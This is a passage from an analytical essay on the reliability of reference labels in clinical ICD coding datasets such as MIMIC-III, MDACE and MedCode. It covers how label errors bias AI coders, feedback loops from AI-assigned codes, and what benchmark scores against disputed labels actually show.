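In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) looked for codes omitted from MIMIC-III. They estimated that recoding the whole dataset would take two coders 115 weeks and cost about $316,000, so they used software instead.

The researchers began with the lists of discharge diagnoses that appear in 92% of the summaries. A typical list has about ten words, such as "Hypertension" and "Hyperlipidemia" under a heading for secondary diagnoses. A program called MedCAT recognised the medical terms and matched them to ICD-9 codes. To keep the work manageable, the researchers included only the 400 most common codes, which make up 76% of all those assigned. They reviewed a sample of the codes the program had missed, gave it 864 more examples from the lists and ran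 it again.

The researchers then compared the program's codes with the hospital's. If the program found a diagnosis in the list but the hospital hadn't billed for it, they counted a possible omission. A qualified clinical coder and a PhD student with no professional coding experience checked 1,580 of these, at most ten per code. The two reviewers judged 87.9% correct, with a kappa of 0.80 between them. The researchers dropped the codes that failed this check.

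Other researchers often quote the result as undercoding of "up to 35%". That was the highest figure among the ten most frequently assigned codes, and the lowest was 0%. For the most common code, unspecified high blood pressure, the figure was 16%, or 3,312 possible omissions.

The true number of omissions could be higher, because the program read only the diagnosis lists and couldn't find conditions that physicians mentioned only elsewhere in the summary or in other notes. It found only about 10% of the codes that the hospital did assign.

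But some of the apparent omissions may have been correct coding. In ICD-9, a patient with both high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease gets a combined code instead of the one for unspecified high blood pressure. The program would find "hypertension" in the list and report a missing code, although the bill already covered the condition. Searle and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with septicaemia, where the program may have suggested the unspecified code for patients whose bills had a more specific one. They don't describe checking for either kind of false alarm.

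The program found more possible omissions for patients with longer diagnosis lists (a correlation of 0.50). Searle and colleagues think coders miss more in complicated cases because they work to tight schedules. This is plausible, but a longer list also gives the program more terms to find, so the correlation would be positive even if coders missed the same share of diagnoses in every case.

Payment is another possible explanation. Uncomplicated high blood pressure doesn't move a stay to a better-paid DRG, so the hospital loses no money when a hurried coder leaves it out. Whatever the cause, MIMIC-III clearly lacks some codes that its discharge summaries support, but the 35% is only a rough estimate of how many.

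### What happened when professionals recoded the charts

For MDACE, Cheng and colleagues had professional coders recode MIMIC-III charts. The inpatient team coded 302 charts, and the professional-fee team, which coded for physicians' bills, coded 52 of the same charts. The coders used ICD-10, which they knew better, and software converted their codes to ICD-9 for comparison with the originals.

| | Inpatient, 302 charts | Professional-fee, 52 charts |
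|---|---|---|
| Original MIMIC codes | 5,250 | 694 |
| Codes from the new coders | 3,414 | 1,630 |
| Codes in both sets | 2,370 | 306 |
| Share of the original codes that the new coders also gave | 45.1% | 44.1% |
| Share of the new codes that were in the original set | 69.4% | 18.8% |

The widely quoted 45.1% doesn't mean that 54.9% of MIMIC's codes are wrong. The inpatient coders gave about 11 codes per chart and the hospital about 17, so even if all the coders' codes had matched, they would have reproduced only 65% of the hospital's. Most of the codes they gave were on the hospital's list.

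Missing documents explain part of the gap. More than 37% of the 302 charts had no operative note, so the coders couldn't support many of the procedure codes. Those codes made up about 950 (33%) of the 2,880 codes the coders didn't assign. Leaving them out raises the match from 45% to about 55% (2,370 of 4,300).

Changes in the coding rules probably explain some of the rest. The hospital had coded these stays between 2001 and 2012, but the new coders followed the latest coding book. Cheng and colleagues suspect this made a difference but couldn't test it because they didn't know how the hospital's coders had worked. Converting the codes from ICD-10 to ICD-9 may also have added mismatches. The coders had confirmed 64% of the conversions, but the software made the others using an official conversion table, which often gives only an approximate match or several possible ones.

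The coders' access to the original codes should have had the opposite effect. They coded each chart from scratch, but they could then look at any original codes they hadn't used and search the chart again for evidence. They were instructed to try to find support for all of the original codes. If they had never seen the hospital's codes, they would probably have matched fewer of them.

This makes carelessness by the new coders a less likely explanation for the low match. In many cases, they could see the hospital's code and still didn't find enough in the chart to support it. But they could only search the notes in MIMIC-III, so a code they rejected could be an error by the hospital, a code that the newer rules no longer call for, or a correct code whose evidence was missing from those notes. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many fell into each group.

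The number of codes a team adds depends heavily on its instructions. The professional-fee team, which had to mark all the evidence it could find, added about 25 codes per chart that weren't in MIMIC, compared with about 3.5 for the inpatient team. This doesn't mean the hospital left 25 codes off every physician's bill.

### How well the MDACE coders agreed with each other

Before the main work began, the two coders in each team independently marked the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

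alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders disagree on 20% of decisions and chance alone would make them disagree on 50%, alpha is 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.50) = 0.60. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa.

| | Inpatient | Professional-fee |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked with a code | 384 | 1,282 |
| Alpha before review | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Alpha after review | 0.97 | 0.96 |

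The agreement figures from before review understate the coders' consistency, because the researchers counted a match only when both the code and its location in the text were the same. In one chart, one coder attached I46.9, the code for cardiac arrest, to "asystole" in the discharge summary, and the other attached it to "cardiac arrest" in a physician's note. Both chose the right code from acceptable evidence, but the calculation counted this as a disagreement. The problem was probably worse for the professional-fee team, whose coders had to mark every relevant passage and so had more chances to differ.

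Cheng and colleagues say such cases should count as agreements, but they don't give an alpha for the codes alone. Some of the other disagreements were real. Coders differed over whether to code symptoms and the external causes of injuries, which aren't essential for billing. One inexperienced professional-fee coder also gave the wrong code for a nerve palsy caused by an injury.

The figures after review have the opposite problem. The coders had discussed their differences and changed their answers after seeing each other's work, and a supervisor had decided any remaining disagreements, so agreement was bound to be close to perfect. An alpha of 0.97 shows that the team settled nearly all its differences on those three charts, but not that two of its coders would agree on a new one. To test that, the researchers would have had to give both coders more charts and measure their agreement again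 before any discussion.

Later researchers have sometimes reported only the higher figures. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes agreement "after adjudication" as high, gives the 0.97 and 0.96, and doesn't mention the earlier results. A reader could easily conclude that professional coders hardly ever disagree about MIMIC charts. Three charts are also too few to support a precise figure, either before or after review.

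MDACE is still useful for checking whether an AI coder can point to evidence for its codes, which was its main purpose. It is much weaker as a set of corrected labels for MIMIC, because its coders lacked some of the documents and worked under different rules.

### Newer benchmarks with labels made for testing

A benchmark can avoid the problem of missing documents by giving the human coders and the AI coder the same text. Yuan and colleagues did this with 207 outpatient notes from ACI-Bench, which two experts coded before arbitration. Each note stands alone, so the evidence for a code can't be in a different document.

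Arbitration didn't remove every doubtful code, and Shing and colleagues' auditors rejected about 10% of the codes they checked. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the two experts disagreed before arbitration. The set has only about two codes per note, so it can't test whether an AI coder can find 15 diagnoses in the chart of a patient who spent a week in hospital.

*MedCode*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Vals AI, comes closer to real hospital coding. It has 2,755 patient records with discharge summaries, progress notes and consultation notes from the whole stay. Two certified coders independently assigned principal and secondary diagnosis codes to each record, then resolved their differences together. They could use a professional lookup tool but no AI models.

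These labels have some advantages over MIMIC's. The coders assigned them for a test, not a bill, so payment had no direct influence, and the AI models receive notes from throughout the patient's stay. But the dataset is proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily audit it, and Vals AI doesn't report how often its coders agreed before they compared answers.

On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on MedCode (63.57%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (59.06%) and Gemini 4 Argon (58.80%). Some newer models scored lower, including Claude Opus 5.5 (49.80%) and GPT-6 Astra (48.49%). These models probably know at least as much about medical coding as their predecessors. They may differ in which conditions they include, but this is hard to tell because Vals AI doesn't explain how it penalises extra codes.

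Most of the models' errors were missing codes. The models did especially badly on mental health conditions and on Z codes, which cover things like a patient's history and vaccination status. Vals AI counts every missing code as a model error. But some Z codes are optional, and coders often disagree about which secondary conditions to record. One of the two certified coders may therefore have left out some of the same codes at first.

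The table compares the datasets by who chose the codes, what they read and how anyone checked their work.

| Dataset | Who chose the codes | What they read | Checks on the labels | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | The hospital's coders, for billing | The full chart | None described | Not reported |
| MDACE | Two professional coders in each team | The notes available in MIMIC-III | Joint review of three charts | Alpha 0.53 inpatient, 0.24 professional-fee |
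| MIMIC-IV rationale set | The hospital's coders; an annotator with a medical degree marked the evidence | The full chart for the codes, the discharge summary for the evidence | Second annotator for some codes in 13 summaries | F1 of 0.53 on the words marked as evidence |
| ACI-Bench outpatient set | Two experts | One outpatient note | Arbitration, then an outside audit of 110 notes | Not reported |
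| MedCode | Two certified coders | Discharge summaries, progress notes and consultation notes | Coders resolved differences together | Not reported |

The missing agreement figures matter because discussion can hide a lot of disagreement. *RuCCoD* (2025), a set of Russian health records with ICD-10 codes, reports that its experts agreed on only 50% of the distinct codes they had assigned to a record. If MedCode's coders started from a similar level, their discussions settled about half the codes that either of them had proposed. Vals AI could let researchers check this by publishing both coders' original code lists for each record alongside the final one.

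## What does a model learn from incomplete or inflated labels?

Reference labels omit some conditions that should be coded and include others that shouldn't be. If the errors are mostly omissions or mostly additions, a larger training set won't cancel them, and the AI coder will learn the same bias. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a single code.

### The effect on one code

Take the code for acute diastolic heart failure. For a given record, let p be the probability that the code is correct, by whichever standard the developer has chosen. Let a be the rate at which human coders add the code when it is wrong, and b the rate at which they leave it out when it is right. The chance that the record carries the code is then:

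chance of the label = (1 − b) × p + a × (1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b) × p

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula. A model trained on the labels learns the chance of the label, not p. If it assigns the code whenever its estimate exceeds 0.5, it is really applying a different cut-off to p:

effective cut-off on p = (0.5 − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

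| Labels | a | b | What the model learns | Effective cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0.75p | 0.40 |
| Incomplete | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 + 0.63p | 0.76 |

With the inflated labels, a record with a 45% chance of deserving the code gets a score of 0.54, so the AI coder assigns the code. With the incomplete labels, a record with a 70% chance gets a score of 0.46, so the AI coder leaves the code out.

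These rates are invented, and the inflated case is severe. If 10 of 100 patients had the condition, coders would assign the code correctly to 9 or 10 patients and wrongly to about 18.

Even so, both sets of labels change decisions only on doubtful records, where human coders are also most likely to disagree. When the record is clear, p is close to 0 or 1, and the inflated labels give scores of about 0.20 and 0.95, which are still on the right sides of 0.5.

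The calculation assumes that a and b are the same for every patient and add up to less than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, the label would give no information about the patient. The calculation also assumes a flexible model, plenty of data and a cut-off of 0.5. A language model that writes out a list of codes has no explicit cut-off, but training on the same labels should shift its output in the same direction.

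### When error rates depend on the patient, hospital or payer

With fixed error rates, the model still ranks records correctly, because a higher p always gives a higher score. A developer who knew the rates could therefore correct the decisions by moving the cut-off. For the inflated labels, a cut-off of 0.575 on the model's score corresponds to 0.5 on p.

A model that ranks correctly can also find omissions in the kind of labels it learned from. One language model, trained on 5.8 million health records from eastern Denmark, identified thousands of uncoded cases of high blood pressure, weight disorders and suicide-related behaviour.

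The formula still holds when a and b vary between patients, but the ranking may change. Suppose the two rows of the table describe two hospitals, and the model can recognise each one from the layout of its notes. A record with p = 0.50 at the inflating hospital scores 0.575, while one with p = 0.70 at the other scores 0.46. The AI coder then assigns the code only to the first record, even though the code is more likely to be correct for the second.

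If the model can't distinguish between the hospitals and each supplies half the records, it learns from average rates of 0.11 and 0.20. The effective cut-off is then 0.57, which looks reasonable only because two large biases partly cancel each other out.

A hospital that codes to increase its payments has the most reason to add a doubtful heart failure code when the patient has no other major complication, because a second major complication wouldn't move the stay to a better-paid DRG. A model trained on that hospital's bills could learn that heart failure is more likely in patients who are otherwise less ill. If inflation varies by insurer, a model given the insurer's name can also learn to code the same illness differently for different insurers.

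Menon and colleagues prove that the 0.5 cut-off stays correct if, for each patient, false additions and omissions are equally likely and their rate is below one half. The rate can vary from patient to patient. They also prove that ranking stays correct, under some further conditions, if errors are most common in the most uncertain cases. Tired coders might come close to meeting these conditions, but coders who favour higher-paying codes probably won't.

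The first result also fails for any cut-off other than 0.5. If both error rates are 10% and the developer wants a cut-off of 0.30 on p, the right cut-off on the model's score is 0.34. Developers often tune the cut-off to get the best F1, but Menon and colleagues show that F1 doesn't have the same protection from label errors. Tuning on labels with the same errors fits the AI coder more closely to those errors.

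A model can also learn coding patterns that suit its training records and apply them where they don't fit. *From Documents to Spans* reports results for PLM-ICD, an older type of AI coder, trained on a mixture dominated by MIMIC-IV hospital stays. On outpatient notes from ACI-Bench, PLM-ICD assigned about five codes for every one the experts gave. It found 65.2% of the reference codes, but only 12.5% of the codes it assigned were in the reference.

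Shing and colleagues found the same weakness in two models trained on MIMIC, which scored about 50 F1 on MIMIC and between 5 and 30 on the outpatient sets. The gap shows how poorly a policy learned from one source can suit another. MIMIC's labels aren't necessarily wrong, because long lists of codes may be correct for hospital patients.

### Why more data doesn't remove a shared bias

In a group of similar records with p = 0.45, the right decision is to leave the code out, but with the inflated labels, an average of 53.75% of the records carry it. With 100 such records, the observed share typically varies by about 5 percentage points either way, so there is roughly a 23% chance that it falls below half and the model makes the right decision by luck. With 10,000 records, the typical variation shrinks to half a point, and the model is almost certain to be wrong.

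If the coders only make random slips, adding and omitting the code at the same 10% rate, the expected share is 46%, which is on the correct side of 50%. A small sample could still mislead the model, but a larger one would make the right decision more certain. Because the slips bring the share closer to 50%, the developer needs about one and a half times as many records to reach the same confidence as it would without the slips.

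More data helps with errors that differ from one record to the next, but not with errors that coders share because they follow the same local instruction, read the same incomplete document or face the same payment rules. Likewise, combining several coders' labels removes individual slips but keeps their shared habits.

*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) describes a shared error of this kind in German outpatient care. When a patient's blood pressure is raised but doesn't yet call for medication, the resulting database record looks identical to one for clear-cut hypertension. Over millions of visits, this may substantially inflate the apparent number of people with the disease, and an AI system trained on the records would treat the inflated number as correct. Routine data checks wouldn't catch the problem because every code is valid and consistent with the others.

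### When AI-assigned codes become training labels

Some future labels will come from AI coders. An AI coder suggests a code, a reviewer accepts it, and the hospital bills for it. The code then enters the billing database, which a developer may use to build the next training set. Unless the hospital records where each code came from, the developer can't tell which ones a person chose.

AI tools are already changing what doctors record. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a report from the AI scribe company Abridge that one Virginia health system documented 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, and a study of a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Dai and colleagues think the added diagnoses may be real conditions that doctors used to omit. If so, the next model would learn from better labels.

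Some research data may already contain such codes. Shing and colleagues say the reference codes in their EHR dataset come from mixed sources and are "possibly AI-assisted".

The harm from the loop depends on what happens between the AI coder's suggestion and the bill. Suppose a model trained on the inflated labels codes every record above its effective cut-off of 0.40, and the hospital bills those codes unchanged. The next model, trained on those bills, learns the same cut-off. The bias doesn't grow, but doubtful records above it now always carry the code, so the labels no longer show that they are doubtful.

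The bias can also build up from one model to the next. Suppose reviewers accept each suggestion in proportion to the model's score, and the hospital then adds and drops codes at the same rates as before. The effective cut-off falls from 0.40 for the first model to 0.27 for the second and 0.09 for the third. The third model would assign the code to patients who almost certainly shouldn't have it.

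Researchers don't seem to have measured this for billing codes, and the closest experiments used images and clinical text. The survey *MLHOps* (2023) warns that retraining loops in healthcare can amplify errors and increase false positives.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing dataset that included the classifier's own labels. The classifier's bias towards the label "dog" grew faster when it had supplied 80% of the new labels than when it had supplied 50%. Accuracy rose in both cases over 90 rounds, because the training set had grown from 50,000 images to 500,000. A hospital that tracked only its AI coder's accuracy could miss a similar growing bias.

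He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained language models on real clinical documents, used them to generate new documents, and trained the next generation of models only on that output. Each generation started from the same original model, so the decline came from the data, not accumulated training.

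By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. In a similar loop in coding, rare codes would be at risk first, and most ICD-10-CM codes are rare.

Hospitals are unlikely to see a collapse on that scale, because they will keep adding records that people wrote and coded. In a study by He and colleagues, mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved variety, but generating more synthetic text didn't. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* reports a similar 2025 finding by Kazdan and colleagues that models collapsed when synthetic data replaced real data but could remain stable when the real data stayed in the training set.

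These results are a reason to keep human-coded records, but they don't show how much real data coding would need. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper about the same risk, stresses controlling where data comes from. To do this for coding, hospitals would need to record who or what proposed each code and whether a reviewer changed it. But a reviewer's acceptance is weak evidence that a code is correct if the reviewer rarely rejects anything.

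### Removing unsupported codes from MIMIC-IV

One way to improve the labels is to delete codes that the notes don't support. Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan at the University of Cologne tried this on 10,000 discharge summaries in *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*. They chose summaries with five to ten diagnosis codes, which left out the most complicated patients.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, read each summary with its codes. It judged whether the text supported each code, quoted the evidence, and suggested a replacement if a related code fitted better. The researchers then had three sets of labels: the originals, a "verified" set without the unsupported codes, and a "replaced" set that also swapped in some of the suggestions. They trained six older types of AI coder on each set, for 18 training runs.

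All six systems had higher F1 with the verified labels than with the originals. With the replaced labels, F1 rose for two systems, fell for the two simplest and changed little for another. Abu Dayeh and colleagues conclude that existing systems perform better than earlier tests suggested.

The comparison can't establish that the systems learned to code better, because the researchers tested each one on the label set it was trained on. Suppose a summary has eight original codes, two of them unsupported, and an AI coder gives exactly the six supported ones. Against the original labels, its F1 is (2 × 6) ÷ (6 + 8) = 0.86. Against the verified labels, the same output scores 1.00. The reported gains therefore combine this change in scoring with any real benefit from training on cleaner labels.

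To separate the two, researchers would have to train one version of the model on the original labels and another on the verified ones, then test both on the same records, using codes that people had checked. Abu Dayeh and colleagues leave this for future work.

People had not checked DeepSeek-V3's judgments either. Wang and colleagues did validate a similar checker, built on GPT-4o, which accepted 95.4% of valid codes and rejected 85.2% of invalid ones. They used it on 865,079 MIMIC-IV codes and report that 84.6% were valid, including 93.9% of principal diagnoses and 83.8% of secondary ones.

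Those are good figures, but valid codes are so much more common than invalid ones that they would still make up a noticeable share of the deletions. Of every 100 codes, the checker would delete about 17, and about 4 of those would be valid. DeepSeek-V3 may have done better or worse.

Deleting codes also can't restore one that the hospital left out. The table applies the GPT-4o checker's error rates to the two invented cases from earlier.

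| Labels | a and b before | Cut-off before | a and b after | Cut-off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 and 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Incomplete | 0.02 and 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.003 and 0.38 | 0.81 |

Using the checker to delete codes nearly repairs the inflated labels but makes the incomplete ones slightly worse, because it also removes some of the correct codes that were left. A developer should therefore find out whether a code's labels are inflated or incomplete before cleaning them.

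The improvement in the inflated case is also an optimistic estimate. A checker that reads only the note can catch a code with no support in the text, but it will accept one based on a diagnosis the physician shouldn't have written. Some of the deleted codes may have been correct, supported by documents missing from MIMIC-IV, though removing them still makes sense if the AI coder will work only from discharge summaries.

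### What other remedies need to know

A developer who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

p = (chance of the label − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

Menon and colleagues credit Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with a way to correct for fixed error rates during training. But the rates are hard to estimate. An audit of billed codes reveals false additions, but to find omissions, auditors also have to read records without the code. If a condition affects 2% of patients, 1,000 randomly chosen charts contain only about 20 cases. If coders missed 35% of those cases, the estimate of b could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The developer would need such estimates for thousands of codes, and perhaps for each hospital and payer.

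A wrong estimate can replace one bias with another. If the developer assumes that a is 0.20 when it is really 0.10, and b is 0.05, the "corrected" cut-off is 0.56 instead of 0.50, and the AI coder undercodes. The correction also amplifies errors when labels are very poor. The correction in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), like the formula above, divides by 1 − a − b. When a = 0.30 and b = 0.60, this multiplies any error in the model's estimate by ten.

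Another approach, learning from positive and unlabelled data, assumes that labels are incomplete but never false. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies it to X-ray reports, where radiologists don't mention everything they could. The method treats findings mentioned in the report as present and unmentioned ones as unknown rather than absent.

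For coding, this approach would suit conditions that hospitals have little financial reason to add, such as the uncomplicated high blood pressure that MIMIC-III's coders often seem to have left out. It would work badly for inflated codes. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, a developer who corrected for the omissions and assumed no false codes would lower the effective cut-off from 0.40 to 0.37 and make the overcoding worse. Payment affects some codes much more than others, so no single assumption will fit them all.

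A developer can train a model on evidence passages without knowing any error rates, but needs to know which words justify which code. *From Documents to Spans* first trains the model on 200,000 short passages, each paired with its code, and then on 248 complete documents with marked evidence, along with some of the earlier passages.

Training on short passages avoids part of the label problem, but it teaches the model only the documentation standard. The phrase "acute diastolic heart failure" should be coded as I50.31 whether or not the patient really had the condition, so an inflated diagnosis can still teach a correct rule. A code that the hospital forgot also does less harm, because it never appears as a wrong answer in the short passages.

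The researchers compared this method with training the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 120,000 full documents.

| Training data | Micro-F1 on MDACE | Micro-F1 on ACI-Bench | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 documents, codes only | 47.0 | 47.9 | 252 hours |
| 120,000 documents, codes and AI-selected evidence | 55.7 | 53.6 | 264 hours |
| 248 documents and 200,000 passages | 57.2 | 67.3 | 22 hours |

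On MDACE, most of the gain came from adding evidence to the full documents, and switching to passages added only 1.5 points. The much larger gain on ACI-Bench may come partly from coding style. The 248 documents came from the training portions of the two benchmarks, while the 120,000 were mostly MIMIC-IV hospital stays. The model could therefore learn from the smaller set how many codes the benchmarks' annotators tended to assign.

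That can't be the whole explanation, because the model clearly learned something from the passages. It scored 57.2 with the full method but only 43.9 with the 248 documents and their evidence and no passages.

The passages also depend on AI judgments. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, extracted many of them from MIMIC-IV and wrote others for rare codes. Only 77% of the initial passages passed an AI check that they supported their codes, so the researchers had Llama replace the failures until all of them passed. People reviewed 4,645 of the final passages and agreed with the AI check on 96.8% of them. This is much stronger support than the Cologne labels have, but it covers only short passages. Deciding whether a documented condition mattered enough to code requires considering the whole stay, and for that the coding model still relies on the labels of 248 documents.

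Better evidence may not improve a model's benchmark score. Li and colleagues trained models on evidence selected by a language model and found a trade-off between predicting MIMIC-IV's codes and matching the passages that human annotators had marked. Some trade-off is likely as long as the labels include codes that the text doesn't support.

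## What does a score against disputed labels show?

A benchmark score shows how closely an AI coder's codes match the reference labels. If some of the labels are wrong, a model can raise its score by making the same mistakes, and a more accurate model can score lower. If expert coders disagree and their answers are each defensible, the score also depends on whose codes the researchers happened to use as the reference.

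### How a less accurate model can score higher

Suppose two models must decide whether to code acute diastolic heart failure in each of 1,000 records, and 100 of the reference labels are wrong. The first model makes the right decision every time. The second, trained on the same hospital's bills, is right whenever the label is right but repeats 80 of the 100 errors.

| Model | Matches on the 900 correct labels | Matches on the 100 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
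|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Repeats 80 of the errors | 900 | 80 | 98% | 92% |

The model that copies errors wins by eight points, although it is eight points less accurate.

Label errors that have nothing to do with a model's own mistakes don't cause this reversal. In that case, the model matches a wrong label only when it happens to be wrong too, so its expected score is:

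score = 0.9 × true accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − true accuracy)

Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would then score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. The order can reverse if the weaker model reproduces errors in the labels. Such shared errors are likely when the training and test labels come from the same hospital, as they do in MIMIC.

To expose the copying, a reviewer has to check a sample of cases where the model and the label agree, as well as the disagreements. The copying model disagrees with 20 labels, and a reviewer who checked only those would find that it was right every time. Its 80 copied errors match the labels, so they look like correct answers.

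### What 73% agreement means in F1

Researchers often report agreement between people as Jaccard similarity and a model's performance as F1, which makes the two hard to compare. For a single note, there is an exact conversion. Let s be the number of codes that two lists share and u the number of distinct codes in both together, so J = s ÷ u. The lengths of the two lists add up to u + s, because that sum counts each shared code twice. Therefore:

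F1 = 2s ÷ (u + s) = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

The two expert teams that coded the same outpatient notes had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.73. If every note had that similarity, the average F1 between the teams would be (2 × 0.73) ÷ (1 + 0.73) = 0.84.

If the Jaccard similarity varies between notes, the average F1 falls below 0.84. For example, two notes with similarities of 1.00 and 0.46 also average 0.73, but their F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.63, which average 0.82. At the extreme, the lists match perfectly on 73% of notes and share nothing on the rest, which gives an average F1 of 0.73. The teams' average F1 must therefore be between 0.73 and 0.84.

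This is a more useful comparison for the AI coder that Shing and colleagues tested. With instructions matched to the dataset's style, the coder had an average F1 of 0.675 against each team on the shared notes, so it agreed with each team less than the teams agreed with each other.

### Why agreement between experts is not a ceiling

A model can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does by making fewer random mistakes. Suppose two coders each make the right yes-or-no decision 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

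Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated annotators. Two annotators applied the same classification rule, but with a lot of random variation. Each labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, F1 averaged 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the annotators and a model trained on their combined labels.

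The model could also do better than the annotators when their thresholds for saying yes differed. It did worse when their decisions depended heavily on information it didn't have. An AI coder that reads only the discharge summary has the same disadvantage if the human coders read the whole chart.

A model can also exceed the level of human agreement by learning one team's habits. A model that reproduced one outpatient team's codes perfectly would score 1.00 against that team but average no more than 0.84 against the other, because it would be giving the first team's answers. A score of 0.90 against one team could come from better judgement or from imitation. Testing the model against both teams helps distinguish the two, since better judgement should usually raise both scores, while imitation should mainly raise one.

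*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) cautions that if a classifier does better than a reasonable model of a human, researchers can't conclude that it really is better, because it may have learned noise in the dataset.

### Beating human coders on MIMIC

In *Read, Attend, and Code*, Kim and Ganapathi (2021) reported that their AI coder had outperformed a human baseline. For the baseline, they hired two certified coders, each with more than five years of hospital coding experience, to code 508 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III test set. The coders worked on different summaries and couldn't consult each other. They saw the same text as the model and chose ICD-9 codes from an on-screen list of 4,075.

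Kim and Ganapathi then compared the hired coders' codes and the model's codes with those on the hospital's bills. They report that the model's Jaccard similarity was 3.9 times the coders', which implies that the coders' was about 10.8%. Together with the coders' recall, this implies that their precision was about 50%.

| Match with the hospital's codes, all records pooled | Hired coders | AI coder |
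|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | About 10.8% | 42.0% |
| Precision | About 50% | 63.7% |
| Recall | 12.1% | 55.2% |

The hired coders seem to have lost mainly because they gave far fewer codes. About half of their codes were on the hospital's list, but they found only an eighth of the codes the hospital had billed. The hospital averaged about 16 codes per stay, so the hired coders must have given about four.

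The conditions may explain much of this. The coders had no time limit, but the job took about 30 hours over a week. Even if each coder worked 30 hours, they spent only about seven minutes on each summary. Kim and Ganapathi say that a typical inpatient coder completes 2.5 charts an hour, or one every 24 minutes, although a full chart has much more to read.

The model had also trained on 47,724 coded summaries from the same hospital, while the hired coders had no such examples. The model could learn how thoroughly the hospital recorded old conditions and which codes tended to appear together, even when the summary didn't mention them.

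The result therefore shows that the model predicted this hospital's bills better than two outsiders could from the summaries. Nobody checked which side was right when the codes differed, so the result doesn't show that the model coded more accurately.

Kim and Ganapathi acknowledge part of this, saying that they aren't claiming superhuman accuracy and that neither set of human codes is an absolute truth. They had considered having two people code each note and a third settle the differences, but ran out of time. Their abstract still says that the model "reaches past the human-level coding baseline", and *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (Kim, 2022) repeats the result without the disclaimer.

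MDACE's inpatient coders, who had more of the notes and could check the hospital's codes, matched those codes much more closely. The pooled counts give a Jaccard similarity of about 38%, and Li and colleagues report an average overlap of 37%. Both figures are close to the AI coder's 42%, although the records were different.

### The same score, with the opposite conclusion

Gan and colleagues concluded from almost the same model score that AI coders were far behind people. They tested PLM-ICD, an older AI coder, on three versions of MIMIC and found average Jaccard similarities between 42% and 47%. They compared these with the median accuracy of 83.2% from the review of British hospital coding and judged the model to be, at best, half as good as an average human.

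The two papers disagree because they use very different human baselines, about 11% in one and 83% in the other. Neither baseline is a fair comparison, because Kim and Ganapathi asked people to reproduce another hospital's bills from incomplete records, and the British studies didn't all define accuracy the same way, as Gan and colleagues point out.

A fair test would give people and the model the same documents and instructions. Researchers would score both against codes that neither had helped to choose.

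### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Some labels are correct but impossible to work out from the text in the test. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common this was in a German tumour database. Staff at a hospital in Mainz had written a short description of each tumour and chosen a code, with access to the rest of the patient's information. The models saw only the description.

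One description was "renal tumour of the right kidney", and the label was C64, for a malignant tumour. The description doesn't specify whether the tumour was malignant. The right code would be D30.0 if it was benign, or D41.0 if its behaviour was uncertain.

Two reviewers independently judged 100 randomly chosen descriptions, then settled their differences with help from a third researcher and a specialist. They decided that 70 contained enough information for the full ICD-10 code and another 19 had enough for the first three characters. The other 11 allowed several categories or didn't fit their labels, including four complete mismatches. The reviewers' agreement before discussion was 0.63 (kappa), so people also disagree about whether a text contains the answer.

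Lenz and colleagues conclude that the highest attainable accuracy is about 70% for full codes and 89% for three characters. After extra training on public code catalogues, their eight open-weight models scored between 41% and 58% on full codes and between 73% and 83% on three characters. The top full-code score of 58% is much closer to the 70% limit than to 100%. But the sample had only 100 descriptions, so the true limit for full codes could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 79%.

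The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a model can guess. If most of the hospital's kidney tumours are malignant, a model that always answers C64 will usually match the label. A careful coder would ask for more information and be marked wrong. A model that scored 80% on this test might therefore be worse for real work than one that scored 70% and flagged the other cases as impossible to code.

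### Asking experts whether the code is acceptable

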